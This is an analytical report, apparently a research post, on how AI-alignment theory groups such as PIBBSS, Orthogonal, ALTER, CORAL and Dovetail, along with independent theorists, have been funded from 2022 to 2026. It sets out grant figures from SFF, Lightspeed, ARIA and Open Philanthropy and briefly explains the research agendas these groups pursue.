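Open Philanthropy also paid only for the fellowship. None of its grants to PIBBSS mention affiliates, who have more time to develop a theory. A funder can judge a fellowship within a year or two by where the fellows go, but judging a new theory of intelligence takes much longer. PIBBSS could point to alumni at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

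The size of the 2025 grants is harder to explain. They came to seven times the 2023 grant and would pay for 56 fellows at PIBBSS's own estimate of $30,000 each, while a usual cohort is about twenty. They may cover more than one summer or a share of the organisation's fixed costs. Open Philanthropy may also have liked PIBBSS's turn towards experiments between 2023 and 2025. That would make the research part of the reason, and Open Philanthropy did describe the aim in both years as finding "insights relevant to AI safety and alignment". The labels prove little by themselves, because a training programme would naturally go under capacity building even if the funder cared most about its results.

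SFF has funded the people PIBBSS recruited as well as PIBBSS itself. In 2024 it recommended $74,000 for Shai's Simplex and nothing for PIBBSS. In 2026 it recommended $647,000 for Simplex, more than for PrincInt's own work. Simplex is only partial evidence for the fellowship model, since Shai was an affiliate and had more time than a fellow gets.

Kidd made a similar point about time. He thought that AI safety lacked "connectors", people who can turn a new theory into experiments that others can build on, and that training one takes a year or two. He considered MATS, at ten weeks, too short for this. PIBBSS's fellowship lasts three months, so his argument favours the affiliate programme, which he funded and Open Philanthropy did not. PIBBSS's own priorities were closer to Open Philanthropy's. In January 2025 PIBBSS told donors that it would spend unrestricted gifts on more fellows before more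 affiliates, so a fellow with a promising theory still has to find other funding for the years it takes to develop.

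## What happened to Orthogonal, ALTER and CORAL?

Orthogonal, ALTER and CORAL each set out to pursue long-term theory with only a few researchers. CORAL still does so with two people, and failed to raise the salary for a third. ALTER combined theory with public policy and lost part of its early funding when FTX collapsed. It is unclear whether Orthogonal still operates.

### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal in 2023, while living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and expected several other researchers to join her full-time. Her view of the danger from AI was close to MIRI's. Other organisations hoped to buy time by restraining their AI systems, and Leake wrote in her launch post, *Orthogonal*, that her group would be "the research that this time is being bought for". MIRI was losing hope in 2023 that such research could succeed in time.

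Orthogonal planned to write down, in mathematics, a goal that would lead to a good future if an AI pursued it, and then to design an AI that could take such a goal as input and pursue it.

The group's best candidate for the goal was QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). In this scheme, a researcher receives a computer file containing a question, thinks for a week, and saves an answer in a second file. Both files exist, so a precise enough description of the world can identify them. The AI's goal is to act on the answer the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question, such as how the AI should rank its possible actions. In that imagined case, the researcher could also reply with a new question for another imagined week, so the weeks could add up to years of thought.

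The AI would estimate the outcome of the imaginary weeks without anyone having to live through them, much as a person can bet on a digit of π before calculating it. A more capable AI would make better estimates, but the goal would stay the same.

Leake, who posts on LessWrong as carado, worked out a mathematical version of QACI with Julia Persson. The formula has to pick out two particular files from a description of the whole universe, and an AI that found some other data fitting the formula would pursue the wrong goal. The second part of the plan, making the formula an AI's goal, is at least as hard, because developers have no way to do that with a system trained by gradient descent.

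One reader of Orthogonal's plan liked its method of working backwards from a story in which humanity survives, but wanted to see QACI solve an easier problem first, such as making an AI that accepts correction or one that produces as much diamond as possible. Success on a smaller problem would also have given funders something to judge before the whole plan was finished.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has only one entry for Orthogonal in its full list of recommendations, $55,000 in the second half of 2023. Lightspeed Grants, which ran alongside SFF's round, awarded Orthogonal $493,000 in two instalments of $438,000 and $55,000. Orthogonal had also received a Speculation Grant of $275,000, and SFF said when it announced the round that this grant replaced the second instalment. Orthogonal was therefore due $713,000 in total, to be paid to its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro.

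SFF has not listed Orthogonal since. It publishes only successful applications, so it may have turned Orthogonal down, or Orthogonal may not have applied. Orthogonal may also have had money from elsewhere or enough left over. At $100,000 a year each, including overheads, $713,000 could have supported two people into 2027.

Orthogonal's own pages don't show whether it is still active. In March 2026 Leake's Alignment Forum profile still described her as its co-founder and head of research, and her appeal for donations to the group was still online, but both could have stayed up after the work stopped. The main posts on QACI date from 2023. The lack of newer public work is weaker evidence that Orthogonal has stopped than it would be for most research groups, because Leake worried that some findings could help others build dangerous AI and planned to publish by default in posts that only people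 with the link could find.

### ALTER

David Manheim founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) in Israel to reduce several kinds of catastrophic risk. Its policy work covered infectious disease, the treaty that bans biological weapons, and adding iodine to salt in Israel. Its theoretical work was on the ideas of Vanessa Kosoy, who sits on its board and is its director of AI research.

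According to *ALTER Israel* (Manheim, 2022), ALTER's first hires were an operations manager and a researcher for Kosoy's programme. The organisation was also planning a conference that October to interest Israeli academics in AI safety.

The table combines SFF's recommendations with the income listed in the EA Forum entry *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, which Manheim last edited in May 2024.

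| Source | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Funds, several grants | over $150,000 | Included start-up costs and Manheim's salary |
| SFF, first half of 2022 | $400,000 | General support |
| FTX Future Fund | $320,000 | ALTER returned about two thirds |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $316,900 | Kosoy's research programme |
| SFF, second half of 2023 | $23,000 | General expenses first, then theory |
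| SFF, 2025 | $60,000, plus a Matching Pledge of up to $22,000 | General support |

By the time FTX went bankrupt, ALTER had spent or committed roughly a third of the Future Fund's grant. It later settled with the bankruptcy estate and returned the rest, about $213,000. It was left with about $1 million from all the grants before 2025.

ALTER does not publish how it divided its spending between theory and policy. The Lightspeed grant is nearly a third of the $1 million, and some of the general support also paid for theory, so theory probably took at least that share. The share could be lower, though, because ALTER considered recommending that part of the Lightspeed money go to a separate project in the United States.

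That project paid for work on Kosoy's programme outside Israel, with Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor. By the end of 2023 it had taken over funding for an additional researcher and had hired Gergely Szucs. Ashgro's donation page lists it as the ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project, so two legally separate bodies shared the abbreviation ALTER, and a donor who wanted to support Manheim's policy work could easily have given to the wrong one.

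The war that began in October 2023 nearly halted much of ALTER's policy work, because the Israeli government had little attention for anything else. Manheim could still write about AI policy, and he worked on a paper about safety culture and on standards for auditing AI systems. ALTER had a new grant for theoretical work but no money for other new projects.

SFF recommended no grants to ALTER in 2024. ALTER had an application pending at the end of 2023 but did not name the funder, so the lack of a recommendation is not good evidence that SFF rejected an application from ALTER.

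According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), all $82,000 of ALTER's 2025 funding from SFF came from the Freedom Track, including $60,000 it had already received as a Speculation Grant. SFF also simulated what its Recommenders would have done with a larger budget. ALTER would have received $10,000 more if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $260,000 more if it had been $15 million larger. At least one Recommender therefore saw good uses for more than three times what ALTER got, but preferred to fund other groups first.

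SFF has not recommended any funding for ALTER in 2026, and ALTER's other recent income is not public. In an undated Manifund profile, Manheim still describes himself as ALTER's founder and head of research and policy. He is also a visiting lecturer at the Technion in Haifa and advises other organisations.

### CORAL

Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Its other member is Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism with her. In their research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, they are trying to build a mathematical theory of agents from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a learning algorithm can perform and how much experience it needs.

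Regret, a common measure of performance, is the gap between what a learner earns and what it would have earned by following the best strategy from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and another pays $1 on 40%. A gambler who knew which was better would expect $60 from a hundred plays, while one who had to find out by trying both might expect $52, a regret of $8. With a good strategy, regret provably grows more slowly than the number of plays, so the average regret per play shrinks towards zero.

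Proofs like this often rely on assumptions that fail for an AI acting in the world. One is that the learner can recover from every mistake. If one of the machines electrocuted anyone who touched it, the gambler could not safely learn that by experiment. Kosoy calls such irreversible events traps.

Many proofs also assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. This is especially unrealistic when several agents interact, because each would need a complete model of the others, including their models of it. Infra-Bayesianism allows incomplete hypotheses. An agent playing a game might assume only that its opponent will choose one of two moves, without giving odds for either, and then pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Such a hypothesis can be true even when the opponent is too complicated to model in full.

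Kosoy wants to use the finished theory to prove that a method of aligning AI works under stated assumptions. Her candidate method is "Physicalist Superimitation", in which the AI would, roughly, infer and pursue its user's goals. The value of such a proof depends on whether the assumptions hold for the systems that companies build. Part of CORAL's work might help with this, since Kosoy hopes that a theory of how learners use regularities built from simpler parts will explain why today's neural networks perform so well on new cases.

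SFF recommended $140,000 for CORAL in 2025, including a $50,000 Speculation Grant. The Freedom Track contributed $71,000, the Main Track $47,000 and the Synthetic Mean Recommender $22,000. CORAL's total was much smaller than MIRI's or PIBBSS's, but it depended less on a single track.

SFF provided only part of CORAL's income. Kosoy reported in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on Manifund, that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. If the whole SFF recommendation fell within that year, it covered 35% of the spending. Kosoy also named as sources the British funding agency ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and a donor lottery, in which people pool their money and one of them, chosen at random, decides where all of it goes.

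MIRI had parted with its own agent-foundations team in 2024, but its support for Kosoy shows that it was still willing to fund some theory. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy personally, while SFF funded CORAL through Ashgro. ARIA funded a project that its *Safeguarded AI* lists under Kosoy and ALTER. Searching the grant lists only for CORAL's name would therefore miss much of the funding for its research.

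ARIA's interest was narrower than Kosoy's. It wanted mathematical ways to represent different kinds of uncertainty, so that people could eventually check AI systems against formal models of the world. Infra-Bayesianism is relevant to that goal even if it never produces a method for aligning a superhuman AI. ARIA's theory projects are part of a £59 million programme, but ARIA does not give the size of Kosoy's grant. It now marks her project as closed, so CORAL needs to replace that income.

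In 2025 Kosoy announced two papers, one on infra-Bayesian decision theory and one on learning from ambiguous predictions. Her doctoral research at the Technion is the same work she does for CORAL and ALTER. SFF recommended no grant for CORAL in 2026, but Kosoy was still recruiting as a mentor in that summer's PIBBSS fellowship.

### Hiring on a year's money

Kosoy appealed on Manifund for money to hire a third researcher, enough to cover about a year of salary, employment costs and conference travel. In that year CORAL would have had to find the person, train them and produce papers with them. The new researcher would probably have needed to look for another post before the first paper appeared. By March 2026 the appeal had raised nothing, and Manifund had marked it as unfunded.

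Kosoy foresaw problems with hiring as well as money. Her list of likely reasons for failure begins with not finding a suitable researcher, followed by hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough. Well over 100 people had answered a 2023 call for those interested in mathematical alignment, but few of them may have had the training that CORAL needs, and a job with only one year of funding would be less attractive to those who did.

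Kosoy has tried to find researchers without first committing CORAL to paying them a salary. In Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, she proposed that participants choose a project from a list and work on it alone or in a group. She told applicants for the 2026 PIBBSS fellowship that CORAL might offer exceptional fellows a paid position afterwards, depending on its funds. Under this arrangement, PIBBSS pays for the trial period.

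ALTER could also plan only about a year ahead. At the end of 2023 it expected to cover its core operations until the end of 2024, but it still described the allocation of its funds as "unclear". Ram Rachum, who had studied cooperation between AI systems there, finished his fellowship and had to look for funding elsewhere, even though a leading conference on multi-agent systems had just accepted one of his papers.

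Longer grants would not have prevented all of ALTER's difficulties. FTX's bankruptcy took back money that ALTER had planned to spend, and the war stopped work that depended on the government. Even a three-year grant, if restricted to Kosoy's programme, would not have let ALTER keep a policy researcher or start another project.

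## Who pays independent agent-foundations researchers and the newer groups?

Jaan Tallinn was the main known funder of independent theorists and the newest groups in 2025, and Dustin Moskovitz appears to have taken over most of the funding in 2026. Both gave through SFF. The British agency ARIA and the Long-Term Future Fund also funded Dovetail, the largest of the new groups. Most recipients are single researchers or a handful of people without their own charity, so the money usually reaches them through another charity.

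### What a fiscal sponsor does

A funder can pay a theorist directly. According to Alex Altair's *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the Long-Term Future Fund paid a $60,000 grant into his personal bank account, and he reported it to the US tax authority as income. Altair leads Dovetail. Tallinn has also occasionally paid individuals directly. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed an "unconditional gift" of $200,000 to Zvi Mowshowitz, which did not go through a charity. The gift came from a committee that works outside SFF's main rounds, in which individuals need a sponsor.

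The sponsor receives the grant, keeps the accounts, pays the researcher and any colleagues, and answers to the tax authority for how they spend the money. Some sponsors employ the researchers, and others pass the money to them as a grant. Either way the donor is giving to a charity, so an American donor can usually deduct the gift, and the researcher doesn't have to set up an organisation to receive one grant a year.

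In return, sponsors commonly keep 5% to 10% of what they receive, which would be $10,000 to $21,000 on a grant of $207,000. The researcher also gives up some independence, because the money legally belongs to the sponsor, which must be able to refuse payments that don't serve a charitable purpose. SFF lists the sponsor beside each recommendation but not the fee, so a researcher may receive less than the published amount.

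Altair had no sponsor when he opened a Patreon page for Dovetail, and he asked people who already earned their living from AI safety funding not to contribute. Their gifts would have come from taxed income and then counted as income for him, so the field would have lost money to taxes and fees each time.

The table gives SFF's recommendations in thousands of dollars, including Matching Pledges.

| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Sponsor |
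|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 103 | 593 | 500 | MIRI and Ashgro; MIRI alone in 2026 |
| James Payor | | 202 | 207 | Good Forever Foundation |
| John Wentworth | | 258 | | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | | 230 | | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| AFFINE | | 244 | 203 | Ashgro, then Principles of Intelligence |
| Live Theory, later Groundless Alignment | | 128 | 16 | Epistea |
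| Iliad | | | 179 | Principles of Intelligence |
| Dovetail | | | 1,019 | Anti Entropy |

These eight recipients have used seven sponsors between them. Sponsored projects make up a large part of the money some of these sponsors handle. In 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure was due to receive about $1.2 million for four outside projects, including Wentworth's and Lorell's, and $1.3 million for its own work. In a 2026 round, SFF recommended $851,000 to MIRI for Eisenstat's programme and AI Impacts, and nothing for MIRI itself.

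### Eisenstat's programme and MIRI

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician and former MIRI research fellow, works on a theory of how minds form concepts. When MIRI and its agent-foundations team parted in June 2024, MIRI had decided against sponsoring the team. But in SFF's next round, in the second half of that year, MIRI was one of two sponsors for Eisenstat's research, and by 2026 it was the only one.

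MIRI has not explained why it would sponsor one researcher but not the team. It may have been unwilling to take responsibility for a whole group, or the others may have preferred to leave. Administering Eisenstat's grants costs MIRI little, since other people supply the money and MIRI already provides the same service to AI Impacts. From 2024 to 2026, SFF has no entry for Garrabrant or Demski, the team's best-known members, though either could be working under someone else's grant.

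The size of Eisenstat's grants suggests that they support more than one person. Garrabrant cost MIRI about $207,000 in 2023. At that rate, the $593,000 recommended in 2025 would pay for nearly three researchers for a year, while the 2024 recommendation would have paid for one researcher for only half a year.

Eisenstat's funding rose nearly sixfold in a year, probably in part because the Recommenders changed. In 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all $103,000 came from the three Recommenders in the Freedom Track, and the six in the Main Track gave nothing. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) simulates larger budgets for the whole round. Another $5 million would have brought Eisenstat $70,000 more, and another $10 million would have brought $130,000 more. Even with that increase, he would have had less than half of what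 he got a year later.

In 2025 the Main Track gave Eisenstat $251,000. The track had three named Recommenders in 2024 and four different ones in 2025. Two of the new ones, Bourgon and Soares, worked at MIRI, but SFF may have barred them from funding a project that MIRI administered. The Freedom Track had the same two named Recommenders in both years, and its contribution rose less, from $103,000 to $195,000. The remaining $147,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Eisenstat may also have asked for more in 2025 or had more work to show.

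### Payor, Wentworth and Lorell

James Payor's recommendation for 2026 is for research on the foundations of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Developers already verify some ordinary software this way. Applying it to alignment is difficult partly because nobody has precisely stated what it would mean for a very capable AI to behave well.

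Payor's money in 2025 came entirely from a $210,000 Speculation Grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Recommenders later settled on $202,000, so he kept the larger sum and received nothing more from the main round. Wentworth had received $200,000 of his $258,000 the same way, and Lorell $130,000 of his $230,000. Early money is worth much more to a researcher with no employer or reserves than the same sum half a year later.

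Payor's grants, about $210,000 in 2025 and $207,000 in 2026, match what Garrabrant cost MIRI in 2023. An established theorist can therefore get about as much funding outside an institute as inside one, at least in a year when SFF approves a grant. The grant has to cover the sponsor's fee and any travel or assistants as well as pay, and Payor has to apply again each year.

Wentworth and Lorell work together on natural latents, the mathematical form of Wentworth's "natural abstraction hypothesis". The temperature of a room with several thermometers is an example. Once the temperature is known, one thermometer's reading gives no further information about another's, because only their separate errors remain. Any single thermometer also gives a fairly good estimate of the temperature. A natural latent is a summary that meets both conditions. If the hypothesis holds for such summaries, human concepts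 should be easier to find inside an AI.

SFF has recommended nothing for either of them in 2026, though its list may still grow. It is not public whether they applied or what their current income is. The 2025 money could have lasted them into 2026, because $488,000 would support two people for fourteen months at Payor's rate, and $158,000 of it was not due until after the 2025 round ended.

Support for independent theorists in 2025 was probably not confined to one or two Recommenders. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's valuations, supplied 19% of the $1,655,000 that the six recipients in the table received that year, compared with 10% of the whole round. One very enthusiastic Recommender can pull an average up, but all six except Live Theory got something from it. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave nothing to MIRI or PIBBSS, and the Fairness Track gave nothing to any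 of the six.

### AFFINE, Live Theory and Iliad

In 2025, SFF recommended $165,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE)'s "Technical Research" and $79,000 for its "Algorithm Design". Main Track Recommenders contributed only to the Technical Research recommendation. In 2026, SFF lists only Technical Research, at $203,000. AFFINE's total fell by $41,000, though the amount for Technical Research rose by nearly a quarter.

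Live Theory explores whether AI could fit a theory to each new situation, instead of using one formalism for all. Its 2025 recommendation of $128,000 included a $70,000 Matching Pledge at 1:1, with a deadline of 31 December 2025. The result of the match isn't public. Groundless Alignment appears to be its successor and has the same sponsor, the Czech charity Epistea. It has only $16,000 in 2026, which would pay one researcher at Payor's rate for about a month, so the group must have other money, work largely unpaid or have stopped most of its research.

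Iliad can count on only $20,000 of its $179,000, because the rest is a Matching Pledge. As a course organiser, Iliad is better placed than a lone theorist to raise the rest, because it can ask former participants and partner organisations.

### Dovetail

Dovetail has by far the largest recommendation in the table, $1,019,000 in 2026, which is nearly half of that year's total for all the groups. Altair leads Dovetail with Alfred Harwood, who is based in the UK. Dovetail says Altair has been a fellow at MIRI and a scholar at the training programme MATS.

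Dovetail's *Our research agenda* aims to help agent foundations become a settled field with shared concepts and methods. It also aims to put the arguments that AI threatens human survival into mathematical form, because the informal versions give little precise guidance on how to proceed safely.

Much of the work concerns what an agent must know about the world to control it. Dovetail has studied a theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, and pressing a switch changes it from one to the other. Someone who presses the switch without looking leaves the final state just as uncertain. Someone who looks first gains one bit of information and can always leave the light off. The theorem shows that, for each bit a controller learns about a system, it can remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed blind.

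The theorem covers a single action and measures success by how orderly the result is. Real agents act many times and have particular goals, so Dovetail (2025) offered new members a project to extend the theorem to several steps or to measure success by usefulness instead of order. Another project starts from a proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. No real agent achieves every goal in that set, so Dovetail wanted a more plausible set with the same consequence. It also invited applicants to work on Wentworth and Lorell's question of whether a natural latent can always be replaced by one that the data fully determine.

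The group does no experiments, but it expects its theorems to apply to machine-learning systems. As with Kosoy's programme, that depends on whether trained systems meet the theorems' assumptions.

#### From $60,000 to a million

Altair began by leading a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams try out research. In September 2024 he advertised a paid fellowship, funded by the $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three, who joined a member of his earlier team. The four fellows earned $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 on roughly 1,000 hours of their time, less than he had planned, and he used the rest to extend the fellowship.

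The fellows had written four posts explaining existing research and two with small original results, but no papers. Altair thought this was partly because agent foundations usually needs more than three months to produce anything worth publishing, whereas fellows in comparable programmes often run one experiment and write it up. He also partly blamed himself, saying that he had produced no result of his own in three years of research and had found it hard to follow four separate projects. He regretted not having the fellows work together.

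New members took about three months to learn the field, which was the whole length of the original fellowship. Altair wanted enough money to hire people full-time for at least a year. His report is a frank assessment by an applicant for further grants. A funder could have read it as a reason to stop funding the work or to fund it for longer periods.

ARIA chose to continue funding Dovetail. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail among its active "opportunity seeds", small projects outside its main programmes, with Harwood as the lead. ARIA's *'Mathematics for Safe AI' funding call* capped each project at £500,000, and ARIA expected most to be smaller. The amount Dovetail received isn't public. Harwood says the grant paid for a paper on whether a powerful agent has to contain a model of the world.

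In 2025, Dovetail planned to use that money to recruit four to six people for ten weeks and keep some of them for a year. It paid a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. By then it thought newcomers needed about six weeks to learn the field, leaving four for research. It asked only for a write-up at the end.

In 2026 the rate rose to £62,400 a year, or £30 an hour, but the terms tightened. Dovetail could accept only UK residents, and the ten weeks had to end by mid-August (Dovetail 2026). In 2025 it had only preferred UK applicants and had offered extensions of up to a year. In 2026 it offered an extension "funding permitting". ARIA's money was evidently running out, and the grant's end date limited how long anyone could work.

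SFF's $1,019,000 grant to Dovetail is seventeen times the Long-Term Future Fund's. At the 2026 rate of roughly $83,000 a year at recent exchange rates, it could pay about twelve researchers for a year, or six for two years, before subtracting the sponsor's fee and the leaders' own salaries. That would allow the full-time hiring Altair wanted in early 2025. SFF describes the grant only as "general support", so Dovetail can spend it on any of its work, including on people outside the UK. SFF expected to pay by the end of 2026, several months after the last ARIA fellowship was due to end, so Dovetail may have had little money in between.

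### How much of this is Moskovitz's money?

If the first amount in each shared entry of SFF's 2026 list is Tallinn's, Moskovitz is giving $1,799,000 (85%) of the $2,124,000 recommended for the recipients in the table. Tallinn is giving the other $325,000, nearly half of which is the pledge to Iliad. A year earlier, Tallinn was the only donor, and SFF recommended $1,655,000 from him for the same projects and people.

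| 2026 | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Moskovitz's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 | 98% |
| James Payor | $9,000 | $198,000 | 96% |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $65,000 | $435,000 | 87% |
| AFFINE | $37,000 | $166,000 | 82% |
| Iliad | $179,000 (including the pledge) | | 0% |
| Groundless Alignment | $16,000 | | 0% |

Moskovitz provided only 46% of the whole round, so his share of this small group is unusually high. Dovetail is only part of the reason, since his share would still be 72% without it. He may have relied more than Tallinn did on Recommenders who like theory. Tallinn may also have been content to leave to Moskovitz some projects that he would otherwise have paid for himself. In either case, Moskovitz need not have formed a view of agent foundations, the kind of research that Open Philanthropy had doubted in 2016.

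The grant to Dovetail looks more deliberate. It is exactly $1,000,000, and none of the other amounts that appear to be Moskovitz's is a multiple of even $100,000. The S-Process normally produces irregular figures, so somebody probably chose this one. Moskovitz could have set it in his final adjustments, or a Recommender could have entered $1 million as the most Dovetail could use.

Four of the six recipients now depend on Moskovitz for more than 80% of their SFF money, and Tallinn would have to increase his contributions many times over to replace him. For now, the recipients benefit from Moskovitz's lack of matching conditions, since Eisenstat, Payor, AFFINE and Dovetail can collect his money without first finding other donors.

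## Has money for agent foundations grown or shrunk since 2022?

Known funding for agent foundations has grown since 2022. The yearly average for 2025 and 2026 was roughly one and a half to two times the average for 2022 to 2024. This estimate includes the grants on SFF's list, some large 2023 grants that the list omits, and what MIRI paid its own theorists until the middle of 2024. On SFF's list alone, the later average was seven and a half times the earlier one.

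### Which recipients to count

Funders don't label grants as agent foundations, so any total depends on which recipients are counted. This section uses a narrow set of twelve: ALTER, Orthogonal, CORAL, the Eisenstat Research Program, James Payor, John Wentworth, David Lorell, AFFINE, Live Theory (with its apparent successor, Groundless Alignment), Dovetail, Iliad and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. It excludes MIRI because MIRI had already turned to advocacy when SFF made its large recommendation in 2025.

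Three of the twelve are doubtful. ALTER also worked on public policy, and Iliad organises courses and events across mathematical alignment. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is the weakest case, because SFF describes its grants only as "general support". *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post, classifies some mathematics research as outside AI, possibly including the institute's.

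### What SFF recommended

The table gives totals for the narrow set in thousands of dollars. The corrected column adds known grants from Lightspeed Grants and counts a Speculation Grant in full where it was larger than the final recommendation. The last column is the corrected figure divided by the total SFF expected to distribute in its main rounds that year.

| Year | Recipients | SFF's list | Corrected | Share of SFF's total |
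|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2 | 78 | 1,053 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 2 | 363 | 363 | 1.8% |
| 2025 | 9 | 1,962 | 2,120 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 7 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 3.6% |

The yearly totals come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 announcement. The 2026 total of $63.1 million is the sum of the individual entries. The 2026 figures may still rise, because SFF told applicants it planned to announce recommendations throughout the autumn.

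Funding for the narrow set more than doubled in 2023 if Lightspeed Grants is included, which is the biggest correction to the yearly figures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list has only $55,000 for Orthogonal and $23,000 for ALTER that year, an apparent fall of 80% from 2022. The list leaves out Lightspeed, although Jaan Tallinn was Lightspeed's largest donor too, according to the fund. With Lightspeed included, Orthogonal was due $713,000 and ALTER $339,900.

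The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is also inconsistent between 2024 and 2025. In both years the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received an early Speculation Grant, and the Recommenders later settled on much less. The list shows the $260,000 Speculation Grant for 2024 rather than the announced recommendation of $53,000, but for 2025 it shows the $85,000 recommendation rather than the $235,000 Speculation Grant. Recommendations to the narrow set rose nearly thirteenfold, from $156,000 to $1.96 million, while the money due to the recipients rose nearly sixfold, from $363,000 to $2.12 million.

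By either method, 2025 was the turning point. On recommendations alone, the narrow set accounted for 5.7% of that year's $34.33 million. Most of the increase came from a larger share of SFF's money, because the round grew by only about three quarters. At its 2024 share of 1.8%, the set would have been due about $640,000 in 2025, less than a third of what SFF approved for it.

The share rose partly because more kinds of Recommenders supported theory. In 2024 all the money recommended for the set came from the Freedom Track. In 2025 the Freedom Track supplied $832,000, the Main Track $788,000 and the Synthetic Mean Recommender $342,000. The Fairness Track gave nothing in either year.

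Speculators favoured these recipients even more than the Recommenders did. Before the 2025 round was decided, Speculators had approved $955,000, or 45%, of the $2.12 million due to the narrow set. Speculation Grants made up 22% of the round as a whole, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures.

The narrow set's 2024 share falls from 1.8% to 0.9% if it is calculated from all of SFF's grants that year. The 1.8% leaves out grants by SFF's Initiative Committee, which chooses recipients without waiting for applications, and a separate $4.1 million round on computer chips with built-in limits on their use. The committee's listed grants total $16.6 million, none of it for the narrow set.

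SFF's total grew by 81% in 2026, but the narrow set's total grew by only 6%. Without the $1,019,000 grant to Dovetail, the narrow set's 2026 total would be $1.23 million, well below 2025.

Five recipients have SFF recommendations in both 2025 and 2026: Eisenstat, Payor, AFFINE, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, and Live Theory or its successor. Their combined recommendations fell from $1,252,000 to $1,052,000. CORAL, ALTER, Wentworth and Lorell had $710,000 between them in 2025 and have nothing in 2026. Recipients from 2025 were therefore more likely to have their SFF funding shrink or end than grow, even though the overall total rose.

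### Stricter and wider counts

Counting or excluding the doubtful members changes the totals more in the early years than in the later ones. The next table, again in thousands of dollars, compares the narrow set with a stricter set that leaves out Iliad, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and ALTER's general support. The stricter set keeps the Lightspeed grant to ALTER, which was specifically for Kosoy's programme. The wider set adds PIBBSS, the Topos Institute, Timaeus and Simplex to the narrow one.

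| Year | Stricter | Narrow | Wider | Wider set's share of SFF's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 400 | 1,450 | 8.0% |
| 2023 | 1,030 | 1,053 | 1,767 | 4.2% |
| 2024 | 103 | 363 | 993 | 5.0% |
| 2025 | 1,803 | 2,120 | 3,630 | 10.4% |
| 2026 | 1,945 | 2,250 | 4,933 | 7.8% |

The zero for 2022 is too low, because ALTER used some of its general support for Kosoy's programme. In 2024, however, Eisenstat's $103,000 was the only SFF recommendation for a recipient that clearly worked on agent foundations.

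The wider set includes groups whose theories are mostly not about agents. The Topos Institute applies category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to scientific modelling. SFF's grants to Topos include money for CatColab, software for building models together. This work relates to alignment because people may need precise, shared models of the world before they can state what an AI system must not do.

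Timaeus studies how neural networks change during training. It uses singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of the space of its possible settings. Two settings may fit the training data equally well, but small changes may barely affect the performance of one and ruin the other. The theory predicts that learning tends to favour the first. Timaeus tests such predictions on real networks, so its work is partly empirical, as is Simplex's.

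Topos accounts for the whole difference between the narrow and wider sets in 2022, when SFF recommended $1,050,000 for it in two rounds. SFF's recommendations for Topos fell to $73,000 in 2023 and were $643,000 in 2026. Counting another $400,000 that the Initiative Committee gave Topos in 2024 would raise that year's wider total to about $1.4 million.

Combined funding for Timaeus and Simplex rose from $276,000 in 2025, all of it for Timaeus, to $1,476,000 in 2026, while funding for the narrow set hardly changed. SFF's donors still funded mathematical theory in 2026, but the growth was in theories of trained networks.

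In 2022, SFF also recommended $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center, which combined theoretical work on explaining neural networks with tests of what AI models can do. Counting the whole grant as theory brings the wider total for 2022 to $3.6 million, the same as in 2025, so the evidence that SFF's support for theory has grown is weaker under broader definitions. But SFF didn't divide the grant between theory and testing, and the testing team later became a separate organisation, METR.

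### How much of the 2026 money was Tallinn's?

If the first amount in each shared entry of SFF's list is Tallinn's, Dustin Moskovitz supplied $1,881,000 of the narrow set's 2026 total, or 84%. Tallinn's part is $369,000, including the $159,000 Matching Pledge to Iliad, down 81% from $1,962,000 in 2025.

Tallinn's recommendations through SFF totaled about $34 million in both years, but the narrow set's share of them fell from 5.7% to 1.1%. The narrow set received 6.5% of Moskovitz's money. Tallinn's funding for the wider set fell by about a third, from $3.47 million to $2.29 million, and 60% of the $2.29 million was in pledges.

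Tallinn might have given these groups more than $369,000 without Moskovitz's funding, because he had less reason to add to projects that already had most of their money. He funded this work on a larger scale in 2025, but he has no obligation to return to that level if Moskovitz stops.

### The salaries MIRI used to pay

SFF's list does not include the salaries MIRI paid its own theorists, so part of the increase since mid-2024 replaces money MIRI no longer spends.

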